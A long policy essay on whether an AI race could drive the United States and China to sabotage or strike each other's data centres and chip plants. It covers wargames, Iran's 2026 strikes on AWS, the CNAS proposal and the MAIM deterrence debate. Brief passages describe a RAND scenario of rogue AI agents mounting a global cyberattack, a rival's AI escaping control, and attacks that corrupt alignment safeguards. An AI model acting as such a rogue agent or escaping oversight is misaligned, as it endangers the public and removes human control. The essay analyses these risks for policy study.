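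Other exercises suggest that officials would struggle to work out who is behind an attack in time to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China stirred up American anger about AI before turning to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, had trouble distinguishing protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion quickly enough to decide on a response. In another series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before a crisis.

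Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Frequent accidents could have a calming effect, because they make it less likely that any particular intrusion is a state operation. If a year had two state operations and two accidents, half the intrusions would be deliberate. If it had two state operations and 38 accidents, only one in 20 would be. But a state could exploit this by disguising its attacks as accidents. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish.

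### Fear that a rival will lose control

A government might fear a rival's AI even if it trusted the rival. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a great power could attack because it fears that the rival will subjugate it or that a superintelligence will endanger humanity. He notes that MAIM's proponents think a rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

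The fear that a rival will lose control of its AI is a separate motive for conflict because it doesn't depend on the rival's intentions. A rival's promise never to use superintelligence against anyone doesn't reassure other states if the rival cannot control the system. Nuclear weapons don't reassure them either, because they deter governments, and an escaped AI might have nothing that a government could threaten.

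But this fear is usually a poor reason to attack. Suppose two states each have an AI programme with a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. The combined risk is 19 per cent. One state considers the limited strike discussed earlier, which has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war and otherwise a 50 per cent chance of stopping the rival's programme for good. The strike would reduce the total risk of disaster only to 18.8 per cent. Stopping its own programme would reduce the risk to 10 per cent without an attack.

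A state that stopped its own AI programme would be more exposed to subjugation if its rival kept control of the AI it built. Both fears are therefore reasons to stop the rival's programme, but fear of subjugation is a reason for the state to continue its own, while fear of loss of control is a reason to stop it. A government that talks about loss of control while rushing ahead with its own AI is presumably more worried about subjugation, or thinks it is much more careful than its rival.

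That last belief could make an attack look worthwhile. If the state thought the rival had a 40 per cent chance of losing control and that its own chance was 10 per cent, the same strike would reduce the total risk from 46 to about 32 per cent. Each side may well think the other is the reckless one. Americans can point to Chinese companies racing to catch up, and the Chinese can point to the American incidents of 2026.

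The two fears can also add up. A government might believe there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will subjugate it and, if that doesn't happen, a 20 per cent chance that the rival will lose control of its AI. It would then see a 44 per cent chance of one disaster or the other, which might be enough to make it act against the rival even if neither fear would be alone.

An attack could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The Modern War Institute essay warns that corrupted data or false signals could damage the safeguards that keep an AI system aligned with its operators' aims, especially if the system is part of a nuclear command network. It suggests that nuclear powers might agree, openly or tacitly, to leave certain AI systems alone for this reason.

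Chinese and American writers both treat loss of control over AI as a shared problem. An article from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, says that instability in one country can quickly spread across the international system. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country can, on its own, manage the danger of autonomous agents triggering a crisis. If so, a state that feared its rival's carelessness would often do better to help the rival with safety than to attack it. Helping would be harder if the same safety techniques also made the rival's AI more useful.

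### RAND's Breakwater game

Researchers use games to study how governments might behave near an intelligence explosion, because nobody can observe this directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about an AI race between the United States and China. Either country might attack parts of the other's AI industry, through means such as cyberattacks or military force, to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first.

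RAND designed the game to explore when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the course and timing of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a related RAND exercise in which players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first argued for a more aggressive American response. The theory of preventive war predicts this, but the exercise is modest evidence for it, since people who favour a hard line may also be more inclined to see AGI as a race.

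Games of this kind are more useful for exposing gaps in a plan than for predicting decisions. A player who orders a strike on a data centre faces no consequences if the strike starts a nuclear war, and a game about preventive attack introduces players to an option they might never have considered. On the other hand, a president with the same incomplete intelligence would be under far more pressure than players, who know the game will end that day.

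### Whether ambiguity can calm a rivalry

Leaders may be unwilling to risk war over something they cannot confirm. In 1964, one of Robert Johnson's reasons for not attacking China's nuclear facilities was that the United States didn't know where all of them were. According to the Modern War Institute essay, chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance could lead to arms racing and more aggressive spying, but it might also weaken the incentive to strike first. Leaders can't be confident of destroying a rival's weapons without knowing where they are.

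CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* points out that the common arguments that AI makes deterrence less stable have had little testing. The same is true of the claim that ambiguity is calming.

If the warning signs in the Bayesian example appeared in 40 per cent of false cases instead of 10 per cent, two independent signs would raise a 5 per cent belief only to about 17 per cent. Because poor evidence keeps people close to what they already thought, ambiguity restrains leaders who start out sceptical, as many influential people in China seem to be about superintelligence. It doesn't reassure leaders who are already afraid, because they can't trust good news any more than bad.

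In the collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't judge one another's capabilities or intentions. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because both sides would come to share expectations. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is dangerous too, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

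The case for transparency is much stronger than the case for speed. A faster race would shorten the ambiguous period, but it would make power shift more quickly, which is when a declining state has the most reason to fight. It would also leave less time to check whether two alarms had the same source.

Leaders do not always wait for confirmation before they attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that international inspectors had not been able to confirm. Iraq, unlike China and the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about open war between those two countries. It is a more worrying precedent for smaller attacks. A leader who would never bomb a nuclear power on a 30 per cent suspicion might still approve a cyberattack that looked like an accident, because the ambiguity that hides a rival's progress would also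 hide the attacker.

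## Attacks and threats against data centres and chip plants

Discussions of AI and war often fail to distinguish between attacks on data centres in an ordinary war, proposals to attack them to stop a rival from reaching AGI, and official threats to do so. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but nothing it said suggests that AGI was the reason. Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the think tank CNAS, has discussed American strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI. No government is publicly known to have threatened a strike for that purpose.

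### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone hit nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Fortune (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first time anyone has deliberately targeted data centres from the air in a war.

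WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that each AWS region has at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one zone fails, the others can take over its work. But Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Iranian strikes put two of the three UAE zones out of action. AWS had designed this system for local accidents such as a fire or a power cut, and it failed when several sites went down at once.

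Three large UAE banks, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and two payments firms reported disruption, according to the news site SoylentNews. The damage lasted, although it looked local and limited in the first few days. Drone attacks disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on 24 March, and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region out of service. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before April. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some of those who had not moved lost their data permanently.

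Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site to identify the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The Revolutionary Guards also said that AWS ran American military work there. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds likely motives that Iran did not announce, such as hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defence missiles and imposing economic costs.

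Retaliation also seems to have been a motive. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that on 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. The Intercept (2026) reports that the semi-official Tasnim News Agency published a list of dozens of sites in the region the same day, including Microsoft and Google data centres, under the label "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". The Revolutionary Guards later threatened American companies by name, including Nvidia, Apple, Oracle and Boeing.

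In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles in response to an American attack on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) notes that Bahrain had not responded to the claim. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been out of service since April, so even a successful strike would have disrupted little service.

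Fear of an AI lead played no visible part in the strikes. AI was involved only as a tool that Iran's enemies were already using. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Iran was attacking what it saw as support for a current war, along with its neighbours' economies. The strikes are good evidence that a state at war will hit data centres and that ordinary commercial ones are easy to damage, but they are not evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI.

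### Whether the strikes disrupted the US military

No public evidence supports the claim in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* that Iran's strikes knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline. Just Security found no public information that the strikes affected American operations, or even that any military was using the data centres they hit. When DefenseScoop asked AWS whether the data centres held US government or military work, a spokesperson did not answer directly.

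The indirect evidence suggests otherwise. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep the government's data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data. *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army had also moved some network and command services from one theatre to another before the war to support its Middle East hub. Some disruption is still possible, and the Pentagon would have had good reason not to disclose it.

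### The law on data centres with civilian and military users

A data centre may hold both a bank's records and a distant army's intelligence files. Israel's military, for example, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

Just Security explains that the law of armed conflict treats every object as either a protected civilian object or a military objective. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself make a data centre a military objective, because the particular building has to make the contribution. When in doubt, an attacker has to presume that the building is civilian. Iran's stated reason for hitting the Bahrain site is therefore a poor defence,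 since the law required Iran to find out what the site was for before attacking it.

Once a building qualifies as a military objective, all of it is a lawful target, but attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian servers in the same building towards that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and it says the attacker must also use a less destructive method if one is feasible, such as a cyber operation against only the military's servers. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" at all, so it is unclear whether the files that customers permanently lost in Bahrain count.

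Backups weaken the legal case for attacking a data centre. If an army has copies of its files elsewhere, destroying one set brings little military advantage, so it can justify only a little civilian harm. A data centre full of chips that run an army's AI is a more valuable target, so attacking it is easier to justify.

A strike to prevent AGI would be much harder to justify legally. An article in Just Security argues that a data centre is a lawful target only if it is in military use or almost certain to be, and that having once been used to train a military AI system is not enough. A centre training a general-purpose model that a rival might use for war in two years would probably not qualify. The attacker would also have to justify going to war. The UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence, but most international lawyers do not extend this to a threat that is still distant.

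### What Jacob Stokes proposed

*Superpowers and AGI*, the August 2026 CNAS study by Stokes, a former White House official, recommends preparing to steal AGI technology and holding an exercise on stopping China from developing it. The study considers four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to develop it, only one has it, and both have it.

He discusses how a "laggard state" could intervene against a rival that was ahead. It could sabotage the rival's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It could also attack data centres with missiles and bombs, which he says "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". At an online event in early September, he said that American agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

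He was therefore asking the government to think through a strike in advance, though he ranked it as the riskiest choice. The headlines obscured this distinction to varying degrees. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) kept the word "consider", but TechRadar's headline presented the proposal as an instruction to bomb. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the strikes as the think tank's recommendation. The alarm still had some basis, because a government that has rehearsed a strike and collected the intelligence for it will find it easier to order one.

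The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "is indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. It also said China would not let "this fantasy" succeed, but did not say how China would respond.

Global Times said the report "openly discusses" strikes, which was more accurate than TechRadar's headline, but it misread Stokes in another way. He had said that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. Global Times took this as an admission that his real purpose was to influence policy. It also complained that the mainstream American media had largely ignored the report, which it saw as indulging war fever.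 A Chinese official who relied on this account would probably think Washington was closer to attacking than Stokes's proposal implies.

### Whether any government has made the threat

No government, including those of the US and China, is publicly known to have threatened to attack another country's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI, though one could have done so in private. Iran's threats resemble such a threat because they named companies and sites, but they concerned a war already under way. CNAS advises the US government and employs some of its former staff, but it can't make threats on the government's behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter one another with threats of sabotage, but no state has announced that it has adopted their plan.

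### How long an attack would delay a rival

There is no reliable published estimate of how long an attack on data centres would delay a rival, but a simple model can illustrate the delay. Suppose a country's AI computing power grows by a factor g every year, an attack destroys a share f of it, and new chips keep arriving as planned. The country will regain its pre-attack computing power after log(1 + f)/log(g) years. The table gives this time in months.

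| Share destroyed | Computing power triples each year | Doubles each year | Grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 11.1 | 19.0 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 20.5 |

If a country's computing power is tripling every year and it lost all of it, new chip deliveries would replace the loss in less than eight months. An attack would delay a country with a poor supply of chips for longer. China fits that description better than the United States does, because of American export controls.

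The table may understate the victim's delay. Replacement chips have to be housed in data centres, which take more than a year to build, so the delay would be much longer if the victim had no spare buildings. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had not restored its Bahrain region and had given no date for doing so. But a government that thought its survival depended on AI would try harder to rebuild in a war zone than a company that can send its customers elsewhere.

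In another way the table overstates the delay, because an attack on data centres does not destroy knowledge. The rival's researchers would still know how to train their best model. They could also keep copies of its weights, which fit on a few storage drives, in places the attacker does not know about. Amazon customers who copied their data out of Bahrain in time could start again in another region, while some others lost their data permanently. A rival with its weights but few chips would have to run fewer copies of its model and postpone some experiments, but it would not have to repeat years of research.

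Dispersal also makes an attack less effective. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the computing power, electricity and expertise that AGI needs exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Dispersal helps only if the sites are far enough apart, as Amazon's neighbouring zones showed. But spreading one training run over distant sites is slower and harder than running it in one place.

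Some of a rival's computing power may be in other countries, and attacking it there would extend the war to those countries. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain started an armed conflict with each country, regardless of Iran's dispute with the United States.

Governments can also protect the buildings. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI data centre project and is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant facilities. In *Amazon Web Services Says Iran Strikes Destroyed Cloud Facilities in Bahrain*, the Iranian outlet ABNA24 cites a report that the UAE is also considering air defences. These measures take time and money, so even the fear of an attack can slow a country's AI development. They also make a single strike less likely to succeed, so an attacker might want to strike before the defences are finished.

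A successful strike would therefore probably gain the attacker several months, or perhaps a year or two against a rival that was short of chips. To stop the rival for good, the attacker would have to keep bombing. The rival might also respond by trying harder, as Iraq did when it began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Such a strike would make sense only if leaders believed that the time gained was decisive, and that belief rests on the first premise of the argument for a decisive strategic advantage.

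### How a nuclear-armed rival might retaliate

If the United States attacked China's data centres, Beijing would have little reason to limit its reply to American data centres. American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, by Colin Kahl's figures. If each side destroyed 5 per cent of the world total, Chinese firms would lose half of what they had and American firms only a fourteenth, which would leave China further behind. Beijing might attack American bases, satellites or power grids instead.

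The same figures make a Chinese first strike look unpromising. To bring American firms down to China's level, Beijing would have to destroy about 86 per cent of their computing power. It could aim only at the leading company's best data centres, but other American companies could then lend that company theirs. This is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's idea of a limited strike that removes the American lead, because a larger attack would make the war harder to limit.

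A state's first response to an attack on its data centres would probably not be nuclear. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, bombed each other's air bases in May 2025 and agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. However, neither thought the other was about to gain permanent control over it. A government that lost its AI programme to an attack on its data centres might fear that, and might also wonder whether the incoming missiles were aimed at them or at its nuclear forces. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea of striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use the height of recklessness.

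### Taiwan's chip plants

The recovery times in the table assume that new chips keep arriving. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that Taiwan fabricates and packages most of the world's advanced AI chips, and that moving such supply chains to the United States will take years. Losing Taiwan's plants could therefore delay American AI far longer than losing many data centres.

An AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely by giving China a reason to want the island's chip plants shut down. Export controls already keep the best chips away from Chinese companies, so China would have less to lose than the United States if production stopped. A blockade of Taiwan would no longer hold back American AI once American plants could supply enough chips, so Chinese leaders who thought that American superintelligence would end their rule might prefer to act before then.

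But stopping chip production in Taiwan would leave the American lead in computing power in place. American firms would still have about seven times as much as Chinese ones. China could keep making its own chips, but Huawei produces so much less than Nvidia that catching up would probably take years. Capturing the Taiwanese plants would not help China much either, since they depend on foreign machines and materials and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. The plants also give Washington a strong reason to defend Taiwan, which should make Beijing more cautious.

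New chip plants in the United States would leave Beijing with less to gain from blockading Taiwan, but they might also make Washington less willing to fight for the island. The most dangerous period could be the years before the plants open, when the United States still depends on Taiwan and Beijing can see that this dependence is ending.

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and AI may never be its main reason to act. A blockade meant to slow American AI development would appeal mainly to leaders who believe in a decisive strategic advantage. AI could also make a crisis over Taiwan harder to settle, because both governments might expect to win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces.

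## Whether threats of sabotage can keep the peace

An attack that would delay a rival by only a few months could still be useful as a threat if it deterred the rival from trying to build superintelligence at all. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

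Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, and say that states are already approaching a position in which none dares to bid for dominance. They recommend that states accept this shared vulnerability and make it as stable as they can. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation unwise.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage of a training run, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure is enough.

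*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a regime as a possible default and lists precedents for sabotaging nuclear programmes: Allied sabotage against Germany in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage against North Korea. These precedents are only mildly encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and neither Germany nor Iran had any to retaliate with.

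To make the threats less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also propose building data centres far from cities and using inspections, perhaps assisted by AI, to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

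In his essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney says that anyone who prefers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to monitor their work and sabotage it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. But if Chinese intelligence can get into a laboratory to check on a model, it can also steal the model.

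### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, even one that succeeds. MAIM mainly threatens denial, meaning that a rival's project will fail and the money spent on it will be wasted. MAIM also threatens punishment, in the form of the wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until its enemy attacks. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it has to act first, by attacking an AI project inside its rival's borders before anyone has been harmed. Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

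In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and ask whether MAIM has them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it? |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | No |
| Visible warning that a rival has crossed it | No |
| Certainty about who attacked | No |
| An ability to retaliate that survives a first strike | Unclear |
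| A response that is very likely to work | Unclear |
| Weapons that stay under their owner's control | Unclear |
| Rules that both sides understand | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test. They argue that MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than a nuclear stand-off. It doesn't depend on retaliation, so it needs no weapons that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because anyone who expects their project to be sabotaged has a reason to halt it, whoever the saboteur might be.

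Hendrycks and Khoja are right about retaliation, but less so about attribution. They also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, since the victim may blame criminals, a different country or its own faulty software. The red line, the warning and the effectiveness of the response matter for any kind of deterrence.

### What has to be true for it to work

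For MAIM to keep the peace, five premises have to hold:

1. States will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as intolerable.
2. They can detect the bid in time.
3. They can disable it.
4. The target will not escalate.
5. Knowing all this, states will hold back.

Delaney divides the argument differently and gives his own guesses for the probability of each step. He starts from his 70 per cent estimate that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. But his figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which could start a war.

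### Whether a bid for superintelligence is intolerable

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between the leader and its rivals will become large enough to frighten anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion, might let a country leap far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. Most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies will fail. This gives a government good reason to watch closely but weaker reason to attack, because it can take the possibility seriously without being ready to risk a nuclear war over it.

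Wildeford and Delaney also point out that training a model is a normal business activity, while launching missiles at a data centre is far outside what most people consider acceptable. MAIM would require almost the opposite norms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but people had seen Hiroshima by the time they accepted the idea. A convincing demonstration of superintelligence might come only when it is too late to sabotage the project.

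### Whether rivals can detect it in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, as an example of progress that outsiders missed. It also describes the opposite mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is about to build superintelligence.

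Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this argument is circular. A state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but it can get them only by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack other targets, such as data centres that do no dangerous work, but that would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

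Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage is enough to begin with, since spies already watch foreign AI projects and laboratories are poorly protected. Inspections could follow once both sides saw that inspections would make them safer. This sequence is possible, but states would have to rely on spies during the most dangerous period, before they had agreed to anything.

The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have. Abecassis reports that some people think an intelligence recursion could go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Even several months might not be long for a government that had to notice the change, convince its leaders and prepare a response, especially if the other state was hiding its work.

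### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even the Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. It is also hard to reach enough targets with physical attacks. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

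Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides down, but he has yet to see it halt AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

A delay could still be worth having. If China were seven months behind and its sabotage halved the pace of American progress, China would catch up in 14 months, provided its own progress continued as before. But if each side halved the other's pace, the gap in capability would stay the same, and the American lead would grow from seven months to 14 because China would take twice as long to reach the current American level.

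Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt for now because data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, their security is lax, and chip supply chains are fragile. Protecting all of this would take a rival a lot of time and money that it could otherwise spend on research. A comment defending the proposal under Wildeford and Delaney's essay adds that stealing a model can also weaken a bid for dominance, because it narrows the gap without damaging anything.

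AI projects may not stay vulnerable to sabotage. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check for errors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is a promising alternative to racing, but they warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

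A threat of sabotage could also fail if a rival reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it. Mazarr argues that the rival could then block an attack, so the threat would stop working just when it was most needed.

### Whether the target would escalate

An attack on American AI could provoke a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, left that option open for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

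Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American warning to show that a threat can work without a precise red line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid in a cyberattack. But if the warning has deterred attacks on the grid, it might also deter China from carrying out a threat to attack American data centres, especially if the attack would damage the power supply.

The United States could also reject the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which it promises massive retaliation, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreement on red lines. It would also preserve the possibility of an outright American victory, which some in Washington would be reluctant to give up.

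In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate everyone else through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Even if they are right, their argument would calm a crisis only if the victim accepted it, and Americans who believed that a damaged data centre had been developing medicines would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

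Delaney still thinks the United States would probably back down, because its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than achieving dominance. A Chinese offer to limit its own AI would make backing down easier. If China attacked American projects and continued to race, Washington would have strong reason to conclude that China wanted dominance.

### Whether states would hold back

Even a believable threat of sabotage might fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue the programme.

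Suppose a government values winning at V, loses C if a rival's sabotage succeeds, and faces a probability p that it does. If holding back is worth zero, racing has a higher expected value whenever p is below V/(V + C).

| Value of winning (V) | Loss if sabotaged (C) | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

When the government would lose little more than the money it had spent, as in the first row, the threat of sabotage deters it only if the sabotage is almost certain to work. Deterrence is harder still if sabotage only delays the project. A government that still had half its original chance of winning after a successful attack would race even if it knew the attack was coming. To deter it, the threat has to include a large C, meaning damage to things other than the AI project. This supports Abecassis's conclusion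 that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

Some critics go further and argue that the scheme has no stable equilibrium, meaning no situation in which both sides hold back and neither could do better by changing course. They treat the prize for winning as practically unlimited, and the larger the prize, the closer to 100 per cent the chance of successful sabotage must be to deter either side. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, an attacker expects certain ruin, so each side does best to hold back when the other does.

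This claim is too strong, because no government values victory infinitely. Abecassis notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high probability of losing a huge investment might deter leaders even when racing had the higher average payoff. An equilibrium can exist, but it is fragile. In the second row of the table, a government that thought better defences had cut the chance of successful sabotage from 70 to 60 per cent would switch from holding back to racing, and its rival might not know that anything had changed.

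Mowshowitz adds that the arrangement works only if everyone knows about it. Each government has to be confident that some rival takes superintelligence seriously and will escalate to stop it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. He points out that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme. He sees a central danger in a real threat that the other side doesn't believe, because both sides would then go ahead and be surprised by the result.

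Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent a race. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion might push a rival towards safer methods. If the rival instead protected its project and refused to negotiate, it would reveal hostile intentions, and others could plan accordingly.

But a government might protect its data centres for many other reasons, including fear of criminals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict. If Washington followed their advice while Beijing followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, Beijing could take a defensive measure as proof of an American bid for dominance.

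### A rival that automates its research gradually

The hardest case for MAIM is a rival that automates its research in small steps. Suppose its companies hand AI another 5 percentage points of their research work every month, starting from nothing, and that the automated part takes almost no time. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when it does 90 per cent. The table compares the rival's progress with what it would have achieved at the old pace.

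| Months since the start | Share of research automated | Speed of research | Extra progress so far, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.3 times | 0.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 times | 3 |
| 15 | 75% | 4 times | 11 |
| 18 | 90% | 10 times | 24 |
| 19 | 95% | 20 times | 33 |

Chip shortages and slow experiments would hold research back, so the last rows probably overstate the gains. But the general pattern makes a red line hard to draw. At 50 per cent, the rival has gained only three extra months, which hardly seems worth a war, but by 90 per cent it has gained two years and research will be fully automated in two months.

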